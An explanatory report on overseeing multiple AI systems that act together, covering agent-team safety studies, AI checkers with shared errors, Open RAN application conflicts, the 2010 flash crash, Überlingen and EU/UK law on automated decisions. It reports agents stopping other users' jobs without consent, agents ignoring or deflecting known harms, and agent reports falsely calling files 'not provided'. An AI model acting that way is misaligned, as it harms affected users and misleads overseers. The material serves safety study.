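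In one task, AI agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the test data, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to reach 95%. Treating those 27 and nobody else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the program could not meet both targets. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that could not message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

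With three of the models, the teams' programs missed many more sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower, so the teams' programs missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. The share was 36 points lower for Opus 4.7, 35 points lower for Opus 4.6, and only 5 and 1 points lower for the other two models.

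Another task was to build a news recommender that attracted many views but showed little misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on another task, therefore does not guarantee that a team will be safe.

The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals for ten scenarios, ranging from waste management at a car factory to helping a client evade sanctions. An AI judge scored the proposals for ethics. With Opus 4.1, teams scored clearly lower than single agents. They scored somewhat lower with Opus 4.7, and the gaps were smaller with the other models.

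Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from research showing that bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency when other people are present. An AI model read the records of each run and noted whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it missed sepsis cases and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did each of these three things less often than its single agents. Some agents that noticed the harm said another agent should fix it, argued that it didn't need fixing, or ignored it. Keeping to assigned tasks meant that no agent in these teams was responsible for the complete program. It is often the right behaviour, though, since an agent that rewrites other agents' work without permission can also do damage.

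Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams on sepsis safety. When the researchers adjusted for three behaviours (testing, noticing and fixing), the gap shrank by 84%, to 3.9 points. They had assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours, so the analysis doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. In the recommender task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that result could have been due to chance.

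They then tried several remedies. The table shows how many points each arrangement added to an ordinary team's safety score.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead and a safety document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | +24.1 | +12.4 |

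The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents, responsible for the safety of the whole system and able to change any file. The safety document was a specification that the manager agent wrote before dividing up the work. In the sepsis task, teams with a lead tested and repaired the program more often. The document didn't increase testing or repairs, and the researchers infer that it made each coder's own choices more cautious. Using the lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy in both software tasks, although it closed only part of the recommender gap with Opus 4.6. In the consulting tasks, an independent ethics lead combined with a safety document also worked best.

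Reviews did not reliably help, whether a dedicated reviewer, another coder or the manager had to approve each part before the coder could finish it. Telling the reviewers to look for safety problems did not reliably help either, nor did telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system's safety.

The study covered only Claude models, and two of its four authors work at Anthropic. Its sepsis safety score also rewards caution alone, since a program that treated every patient would get a perfect score. The results show how to make a team about as cautious as a single agent, but not whether that is the right balance between safety and cost.

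### When one AI system approves another's actions

Many systems use one AI to approve another's actions. If no person takes part, the decision is both directly executed and a combination of AI outputs, even though it needs approval first.

An AI checker can review every action and answer within seconds, and it doesn't get tired. The checker that blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's test did as well late in a session as early on, unlike the human testers. But if a checker wrongly allows one kind of command, it may allow it every time, whereas different people might catch it occasionally.

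Shared errors reduce the benefit further. Suppose a checker misses 10% of wrong proposals at random, so it stops 900 out of 1,000. If 300 of the 1,000 come from misconceptions that the checker shares, it approves all of those and 10% of the other 700, so it stops only 630. Testing the checker with planted errors may not reveal this, because the proposing system didn't make them.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured a similar effect by using one model's answers to grade other models. The grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong. A weak checker could therefore approve shared mistakes and block good actions by a stronger system.

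Giving the checker different evidence is probably more useful than using a different model, though a different model may also help. A checker that reads only the proposer's explanation can repeat the proposer's mistake, but it can discover that the explanation is wrong if it runs the program, queries the database or reads a separate sensor. Designers also need to decide what the checker examines. In *Aligning AI Teams*, reviewers approved individual parts, but the failures appeared when the parts worked together.

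### Where a person can take part

A person can review each output before the software combines it with the others. This may catch a bad forecast, but it requires many reviews and can miss problems that arise only in combination. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) makes this argument about systems of agents and suggests placing human checks on the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents and the criteria for accepting the final result.

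A person can also control the rule for combining outputs by choosing the weights, the number of votes an action needs, and what happens when the systems disagree. As with other oversight done in advance, that person doesn't see the individual cases.

One common rule sends a case to a person whenever the systems disagree. In the example of three voters with a shared cause, this would refer about 19% of cases, and the person could correct the errors among them. But the person would never see the 3.0% of cases in which all three systems are wrong together, which make up about two thirds of the majority's 4.4% error rate. If the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong in 2.8% of cases, and all three systems would be wrong together in only 0.1%. An organisation could also send people a random sample of unanimous decisions to estimate how many are wrong.

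Finally, a person can approve the combined result. This takes only one review, but the screen should show the reviewer the separate outputs and any disagreement between them. In the cooling plant, an engineer who sees only "6 °C" can't tell that the program chose it because of an implausible price forecast.

A person with one vote alongside two AI systems has less control than they would with any approval step. If the systems can outvote the person, the person can influence the decision but can't stop it.

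### Records for tracing an error

To find the cause of a bad joint decision, investigators need to reconstruct what each system received and produced:

- *Inputs and outputs:* the data each system used, its output, the time and the version of the model.
- *Handoffs:* the messages between systems, and whether each factual claim came from a source or from another agent.
- *The combining rule:* its version, weights and thresholds at the time, and the votes it counted.
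- *Approvals and actions:* who or what approved the result, the command that the software sent and what the equipment then did.

With these records, an engineer can test possible causes one at a time. Suppose the program sent 6 °C to the chiller on an afternoon when 7 °C would have been better. The engineer can replace the load forecast with the actual load and run the combining program again. If it outputs 7 °C, the load forecast was the likely cause. If it still outputs 6 °C, the engineer can do the same with the electricity price and then examine the weights. If more than one replacement corrects the result, the error had several causes.

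Language-model agents are harder to investigate by rerunning them, because they may respond differently the next time. The software therefore has to save their original outputs. It also has to log their actions, since an agent's own account of what it did may be wrong. Shekkizhar and colleagues found final reports that described files as "not provided" when another agent had them and had not been asked for them. Without logs of each agent's actions, an outsider could not have told whether such a statement was a mistake or a deception.

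## Separate AI systems acting on the same equipment or market

Suppose an office building uses one company's AI system to run its chillers and another company's to run its fans. The chiller system raises the chilled water temperature by a degree to save energy. The air leaving the coils gets warmer, so the fan system speeds up the fans, which may use more electricity than the chillers saved. The two systems never exchange outputs, but they affect each other because each changes the temperatures that the other measures.

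Each system may be working exactly as its vendor intended, but no rule settles what should happen when their objectives conflict.

### Applications that share a mobile network

Engineers have studied this problem in detail in mobile networks. *Open RAN* (open radio access network) is a design for the part of a network that connects phones to base stations. It lets operators mix equipment and software from different vendors. A controller near the base stations runs applications called *xApps*, many of which are trained models. xApps read measurements and adjust radio settings in cycles of 10 milliseconds to one second. One xApp might save energy while another spreads phones evenly across cells, the areas that the antennas serve.

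Under the specifications of the O-RAN Alliance, the industry body behind the design, vendors must train and validate each model before an operator uses it. As Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025), in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, point out, applications that have passed can still conflict when they run together. The specifications distinguish three kinds of conflict:

- *Direct conflict*: applications request incompatible values for the same setting. For example, one raises a cell's transmit power to reach phones at the edge, and another lowers it to reduce interference with neighbouring cells.
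- *Indirect conflict*: applications change different settings that affect the same measure of performance. One may adjust the point at which phones switch to the next cell, while another tilts the antenna. Both changes move the cell's effective boundary.
- *Implicit conflict*: applications change different settings for different purposes and interfere in a way that isn't obvious beforehand. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, give the example of an application that moves phones out of a crowded cell while an energy-saving application turns down the power of the neighbouring cells. The phones arrive in cells with a weak signal, and more of the handovers fail.

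### How two correct applications undo each other's work

Suppose 100 phones share two cells, A and B. When B transmits at low power, it serves 30 phones and A serves 70. At high power B reaches further, and each cell serves 50. Two applications can change B's power:

- The load balancer raises it when A has at least 20 more phones than B.
- The energy saver lowers it when A could take over B's outermost phones and still have no more than 75.

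| Minute | B's power | Phones on A | Phones on B | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | 70 | 30 | The load balancer raises B's power, because A has 40 more phones |
| 1 | High | 50 | 50 | The energy saver lowers it, because A would have only 70 |
| 2 | Low | 70 | 30 | The load balancer raises it again |

If each application acts as soon as its condition is met, the cycle never ends. At one change a minute, the network moves phones between cells 1,200 times an hour for no benefit. Either power level would be acceptable if it stayed constant. Raising the load balancer's threshold from 20 phones to 50 would stop the cycle at low power, but an engineer would have to look at both rules to realise this.

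Real applications can cycle much faster. Wadud and colleagues cite sandbox tests of two applications, one that maximised throughput (the amount of data delivered per second) and one that saved energy. Throughput fell by half once the applications' decisions began to oscillate.

### Finding a conflict

Software can detect a direct conflict before it does harm by checking whether two pending requests concern the same setting. Indirect and implicit conflicts are usually noticed only after performance drops. In the process Wadud and colleagues describe, a monitor compares each performance measure with its target. When a measure misses its target, a detector looks up which settings changed recently, which applications use them and which measures they are known to affect. If the records show no link between the changed setting and the missed target, the conflict may be implicit.

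A single cell can have more than 2,000 adjustable settings. Even 20 applications sharing five settings produce about 10,000 combinations to check in each cycle. Wadud and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to classify conflicts, which they did 3.2 times faster than fixed rules and with nearly perfect accuracy. But the study relied on simulated conflicts, because real cellular networks rarely produce every kind, and a classifier may do worse on a dependency missing from the simulations.

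### Resolving it by priority

The simplest way to resolve a conflict is to rank the applications and reject the lower-ranked one's request. Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) tested this over the air with one base station and three phones in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*. Every ten seconds, one application gave a priority group of users more of the radio capacity than a second group, and another application divided the capacity equally between them.

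With one phone in each group, both applications calculated an equal split, so they didn't conflict. When another phone joined the priority group, the first application's formula gave that group about 58% of the capacity, while the second still gave it 50%. Without conflict resolution, the phones' download speeds then fluctuated, in one case between about 10 and 24 megabits per second. In ten other runs, the controller rejected the equal-split application's requests whenever the two applications disagreed.

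| Average of ten runs | No conflict resolution | Priority rule |
|---|---|---|
| Download speed (megabits per second) | 14.2 | 15.1 |
| Variation in speed (standard deviation) | 2.96 | 0.65 |

The rule reduced the variation by 78%, and every run with it was steadier than any run without it. The small rise in average speed could be due to chance, since the averages differed a lot from run to run. When the applications conflict, the rule always overrides the one that favours equal shares, so it sacrifices that objective.

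### Compromise values and scheduling

A controller can choose a value between two conflicting requests instead of rejecting one. If an energy-saving application requests 10 watts and a coverage application requests 40, giving the first request twice the weight of the second would set the power to 20 watts. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues, 2026) chooses the weights by testing candidate values on a digital twin of the network.

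The arbiter also compares the twin's predictions with what happens in the live network. If the error grows too large, the arbiter stops using the twin and returns to the best setting it has already observed there. In simulations with a badly inaccurate twin, this check cut the shortfall from the best achievable result by about 95%, compared with using the twin throughout. The method needs a warm-up period. It also assumes that the best setting stays roughly the same, so the setting it returns to could be a poor choice after a sudden change in traffic.

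A scheduler avoids some conflicts by deciding which applications may run at a given moment. Cinemre and colleagues trained a scheduler for a simulated network whose applications allocate power and radio capacity. The scheduler achieved the highest total data rate when it could also choose from a set of simpler baseline applications. Training the applications to cooperate is an alternative, but they often come from different vendors, and nobody can predict which ones an operator will combine.

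### When to leave a conflict alone

Some conflicts resolve without intervention because the requests cancel out. In *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026) consider a coverage application that requests 1 decibel more power while an energy-saving application requests 1 decibel less. The signal should then stay the same. Whether that is acceptable depends on how strong the signal already is and how far off the prediction could be.

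Signal strength is measured in dBm, and values closer to zero are stronger. In the paper's example, the signal must not fall below −95 dBm, and past errors suggest a margin of 3.36 decibels. If the predicted signal is −90 dBm, the controller allows both requests, because the signal would be strong enough even if the prediction were wrong by the whole margin. At −102 dBm, it blocks the power cut. At −95 dBm, the prediction is too close to the limit to settle the question, so the controller delays the cut and waits for new measurements, for a limited number of cycles. In a simulation with 13 base stations and 117 phones, this approach reduced unnecessary interventions by 30% and was as energy-efficient as a fixed priority rule.

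Intervening in a conflict uses computation, adds messages and causes delay. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN*, a 2026 paper by the same three researchers, presents a method that estimates these drawbacks and intervenes only when the expected benefit exceeds them by a fairly large margin. Simulations with four applications produced about 118 conflicts per run. The method intervened in 19.8% of them, postponed a decision in 66.8% and ignored 13.4%.

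| Policy | Interventions per run | Net benefit per intervention | Net benefit per conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 0 | – | 0 |
| Proposed method | 23.4 | 0.132 | 0.027 |
| Always intervene | 118.3 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Intervene whenever the expected benefit exceeds the cost | 53.0 | 0.103 | 0.047 |

The paper emphasises that each intervention by its method was worth 3.9 times as much as one made under a policy of always intervening. But the method intervened so rarely that its total benefit was lower than that policy's, and the simple rule in the last row did best. The benefits come from the paper's own formula, not from measured network performance.

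### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs also act on a shared state: a market's prices and volumes. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The programs were conventional automation, but the crash shows how simple rules can interact.

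The official account of the flash crash is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes its narrative and analyses the trading records. At 2:32 p.m. that day, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

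High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon began reselling them to each other. In about 15 seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with, according to official figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

The program aims to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, so if 10,000 trade, it aims to sell 900 in the next. Selling in proportion to volume can be sensible because high volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass contracts back and forth. If this raises it to 80,000, the program aims to sell 7,200, although no new investor wants them. Volume during the crash was nearly eight times its earlier level, and CNNMoney reports that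 the program sold more as volume rose.

The futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. At 2:45:28 p.m., the exchange's software automatically paused trading in them for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. CME Group, which runs the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery and notes that the share markets had no such mechanism and kept falling. The company has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' account also describes some shares falling further after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels.

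Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". A reviewer could have objected to the selling program's lack of a price limit, but its individual orders followed its instructions. The pause worked without identifying a faulty program because it responded to market conditions and halted all trading in the futures.

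### The Überlingen collision of 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both carried TCAS, a conventional automatic system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and advises them how to avoid a collision. The systems on two aircraft coordinate so that one advises its crew to climb and the other advises its crew to descend. They coordinated correctly that night, but an air traffic controller had just told the Tupolev crew to descend.

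Germany's air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). The times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Tupolev's crew starts to descend |
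| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's crew starts to follow its TCAS advice |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Either plan would have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The controller's plan was for the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed level, and TCAS's was for the Tupolev to climb while the Boeing descended. Combining them was dangerous because both aircraft could then descend. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction, and one pilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but the commanding pilot answered that the controller was guiding them down.

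The BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the danger too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advice. It also found deeper causes: the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the air traffic company had for years tolerated only one controller working during quiet nights. According to *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page on the pilot's website Code7700, the International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees that crews should follow TCAS over a controller.

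If two automatic systems have coordinated their actions, overriding only one can be more dangerous than leaving both alone. The case therefore complicates the idea that a person should always be able to overrule a machine.

### One agent per user or one for everyone

AI agents working for different people can get in each other's way too. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams in which each user had their own agent with a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone. They ran 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba:

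- *Computing budget.* Between 4 and 16 researchers want to run more jobs overnight than their shared budget allows.
- *Release queue.* Four programmers each want a code change fixed and merged before a deadline, but there isn't time to test them all.
- *Clinic.* Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic. To fit one in, an agent has to move a routine appointment, rebook that patient and notify them.
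- *Personal assistant.* Groups of 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them has a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

The agents in a team could message each other. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Claude Opus 5 and the second is for Claude Sonnet 5.

| Setting | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
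| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Release queue | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient booked in time and the other patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |
| Personal assistant | The specific request honoured | About twice the team's rate | About half the coordinator's rate |

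In the clinic, the gap between the coordinator and the team was largest for GPT-5.6-sol when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. The coordinator succeeded in 92.6% of cases and the team in 56.9%. The gap shrank to 4 points when each patient gave all the facts in one call, which suggests that the team had trouble combining the facts and acting on them.

Without messages, the teams did far worse with the computing budget, at 7% and 2%, and rarely honoured the request in the personal assistant setting. But in the clinic, teams of Opus 5 agents did better without messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%) in the runs compared. They could still pass on information through shared patient notes and the calendar.

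### How the agents got in each other's way

In the computing task, fewer agents acted as teams grew. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a good group result can hide unfair treatment of one user.

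In the personal assistant setting, an agent often placed the order before it had read its messages. The specific request had been sent to that agent in at least 94% of completed team runs, but it was in the text the model was working from in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with and without software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With the block, agents honoured the request in 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs and 62.3% of the Sonnet 5 runs, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% without it. Letting only a lead agent place the order made almost no difference.

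A lead that ranked jobs by value helped with the computing budget. Teams of four and eight with this lead beat the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. In the clinic, better instructions were enough for the teams to beat the coordinator. Telling every agent to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised the teams' success to 95.3% and 91.8%. The coordinator didn't have these instructions, so the comparison favours the teams.

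The researchers designed the scenarios to create competition, so the gaps don't show how often separate agents cause trouble in ordinary use. Cosmos Institute's *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes a less controlled trial in which each participant had a personal agent. The agents used up shared credits, and helping individual participants did not automatically benefit the village as a whole.

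### Oversight of the whole

As with joint AI decisions, separate approvals can miss a fault in the combination. Suppose an engineer had to approve each change requested by the two mobile network applications. "Raise B's power to relieve A" and "Lower B's power, since A has room" are both reasonable requests, so an engineer who looked at one at a time could approve the whole useless cycle. A log of every change to B's power, by either application, would reveal the problem within minutes, and software could raise an alarm when a setting keeps reversing.

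Limits also have to cover the systems' combined effect. If four AI systems in a building may each draw up to 300 kilowatts from a 1,000-kilowatt supply, run-time assurance on each one could allow every command while the total reached 1,200 kilowatts. The building also needs a limit on the total and a rule for which system reduces its draw.

Someone also needs the authority to halt all the systems, since stopping one may leave the others responding to conditions that no longer exist. The halt must leave the equipment in a safe state. A futures market can pause trading for five seconds, and a base station can keep its last settings. Two aircraft on a collision course can't stop, so their crews need to know beforehand which instruction takes precedence.

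### The cost of a central arbiter

A central arbiter that approves or adjusts every action could provide all of this, but it adds delay. An xApp that works in 10-millisecond cycles cannot wait long for an answer, and the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of applications. An arbiter with a faulty model can make every decision worse, as the simulations with an inaccurate digital twin showed. If the arbiter crashes, either all the applications lose control of the network or they go back to acting without coordination.

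With Sonnet 5, a single coordinator achieved only 32% of the possible value in the computing task, even though it had every user's request. Users must also trust it with all their information and with deciding whose request to refuse. In a market or between companies, there may be no coordinator that all the parties would accept, and Paliskara and colleagues caution that a team lead won't always be available in systems that arise without a designer.

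An organisation can avoid some of these drawbacks by keeping the arbiter out of routine decisions. The separate systems then act freely within shared limits, and the arbiter steps in only when they approach a limit or a setting keeps reversing. Each system also needs a safe way to continue if the arbiter fails. At Überlingen, the controller was the central arbiter and TCAS was the backup. TCAS gave workable advice 36 seconds before the collision, but the rules did not make it clear enough that the crews should follow it.

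## What law and official guidance require of each role

Rules on AI outputs base duties on the part a person plays in a decision, but they define that part differently. The same arrangement can therefore count as a human decision under one rule and an automated decision under another.

### Article 22 and automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. This covers software rejecting an online credit application, for example, but not software setting a chiller's target temperature.

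An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. This review happens after the decision is made, so a rejected applicant who does nothing stays rejected, and the output is still an executed decision.

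The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. In it, the EU's Court of Justice treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

### When a score is already a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions about contracts.

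The gate and switch test gives SCHUFA's argument some support. A score alone refuses nobody a loan, and if a bank employee has to make the final decision, the employee is a gate. The court nevertheless found that SCHUFA's score met all three conditions of Article 22:

1. *There is a decision.* The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
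2. *The decision is based solely on automated processing.* Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
3. *It significantly affects the person.* According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

A score is therefore a decision in its own right when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the logic of its scoring to OQ. The lender might have to, but lenders generally don't have that information, so nobody could give OQ the explanation she had a right to. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that the credit agency, not just the lender, must now comply with Article 22.

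The causal test depends on how a process is connected, while the CJEU relied on how lenders behaved. An output can therefore be a proposal in engineering terms and a decision in law if the people who receive it nearly always follow it. The judgment sets no percentage for "draws strongly", so a bank whose staff depart from the score in one case out of five can't be sure whether the score counts as a decision. The judgment's effect is also less clear when one company both produces the score and acts on it. An employer whose own software scores applicants already has the information that OQ's lender lacked, so the argument about the missing explanation is weaker there, although a rejected applicant is no better off.

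In February 2025, the same court ruled on what the explanation must contain, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to a comprehensible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

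### Plans to change the European rule

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The dispute is about when a contract makes an automated decision "necessary". Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, argues that a company could justify automation simply because its business model depends on it. For example, a lender that offers only instant loans could argue that no employee can answer within seconds. Domínguez de Olazábal works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a group that campaigns against the package.

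EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The member states' governments agreed on their position in October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed on its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until the two sides adopt a final text.

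### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22. Under the new test, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling.

An employee who signs every rejection unread is a gate, but would probably fail this test, so British law has made it harder for companies to pass off a formality as a human decision. Companies also have less reason to do so, because failing the test has milder consequences than in the EU. The Act generally permits significant automated decisions as long as the organisation informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive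 data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

### Article 14 and effective oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates AI systems rather than individual decisions. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

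Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation. An AI system can execute its outputs directly and still comply.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left its wording alone but postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late:

| AI systems | Original start | Present start |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
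| Safety components of certain regulated products, such as lifts, and some products that are themselves AI systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The requirements do not apply to a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of such systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

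Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose and the harm it could do. The European Union's high-risk list includes safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Under the EU's amendments, an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation. A model that reduces an office's cooling bill would not normally be high-risk, whether or not an engineer approves its set-points. A similar model that runs a town's heating network might be, if a failure could leave homes without heat in winter.

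One exemption depends more on an output's role. A system on the Act's list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only prepares material for a human assessment and doesn't materially influence the outcome. A system whose recommendations shape the result would not qualify just because a person has to approve them. A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

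### Supervision from outside or a required decision

Baum and Laux prefer a person who is well prepared to intervene over one who approves outputs carelessly, and they apply this preference to Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 14 of the EU AI Act. As worded, Article 22 depends on whether a person took part, so an employee who approves everything unread could satisfy it. Article 14 may protect people better because it depends on whether a person was prepared and able to correct the system.

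Their criticism fits the wording of Article 22 better than its official interpretation. European data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. This is close to Britain's new test.

Baum and Laux also warn about giving both jobs to one person. A loan officer who must approve each loan is part of the process, and may be too used to the AI system's recommendations to notice that it has begun to reject good applicants. If nobody else can watch individual decisions, they recommend that someone independent review the overall pattern. They also suggest that the software show the officer where an independent benchmark differs from the officer's judgment.

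The reason to require a human decision is that some actions can't be corrected in time. Sharma and Pursiainen recommend mandatory approval for decisions such as restoring or reconfiguring a service after a failure, where an error could cause major physical, social or environmental harm. A person should take control before the action starts.

EU law already requires human approval for some uses of AI output. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, deployers of systems that identify people remotely from faces or other biometric data may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to take any decision to suspend or close the account of someone who works through an app. The directive's provisions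 on human review cover decisions that automated systems take or support, as *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) explains. A courier can therefore have a decision reviewed even if a manager made it on an AI system's advice, without having to prove that the manager approved the advice without considering it.

Even when a person must approve an action, the outcome depends on that person's judgment. In Anthropic's study, human testers approved 86% of dangerous commands, though the commands needed their approval to run. Having a person monitor a system without approving each action can also fail, as the Tempe crash showed.

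### Guidance for industrial plants

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published voluntary guidance for operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. It distinguishes passive AI systems, which make recommendations, from active ones, which directly influence control.

Operators can feed a passive system's recommendations into the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. The agencies advise more caution with active systems, because a problem can escalate before the operators know about it. They tell owners to "limit active control" of equipment by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delay. Where an AI system updates the control logic itself, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention.

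This advice is not a ban, and the agencies do not say whether the person must approve each action or only be able to stop it. A cooling system that acts alone within set limits and alerts an engineer at a threshold could arguably follow the advice. The agencies are firmer about language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants because they can invent plausible but false information.

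CISA and its partners recommend several kinds of record:

- an inventory of the AI components and of everything else that relies on them;
- logs of each AI component's inputs and outputs, with times;
- a separate identity for the AI system in the logs, so that investigators can tell its actions from those of a person or an ordinary machine.

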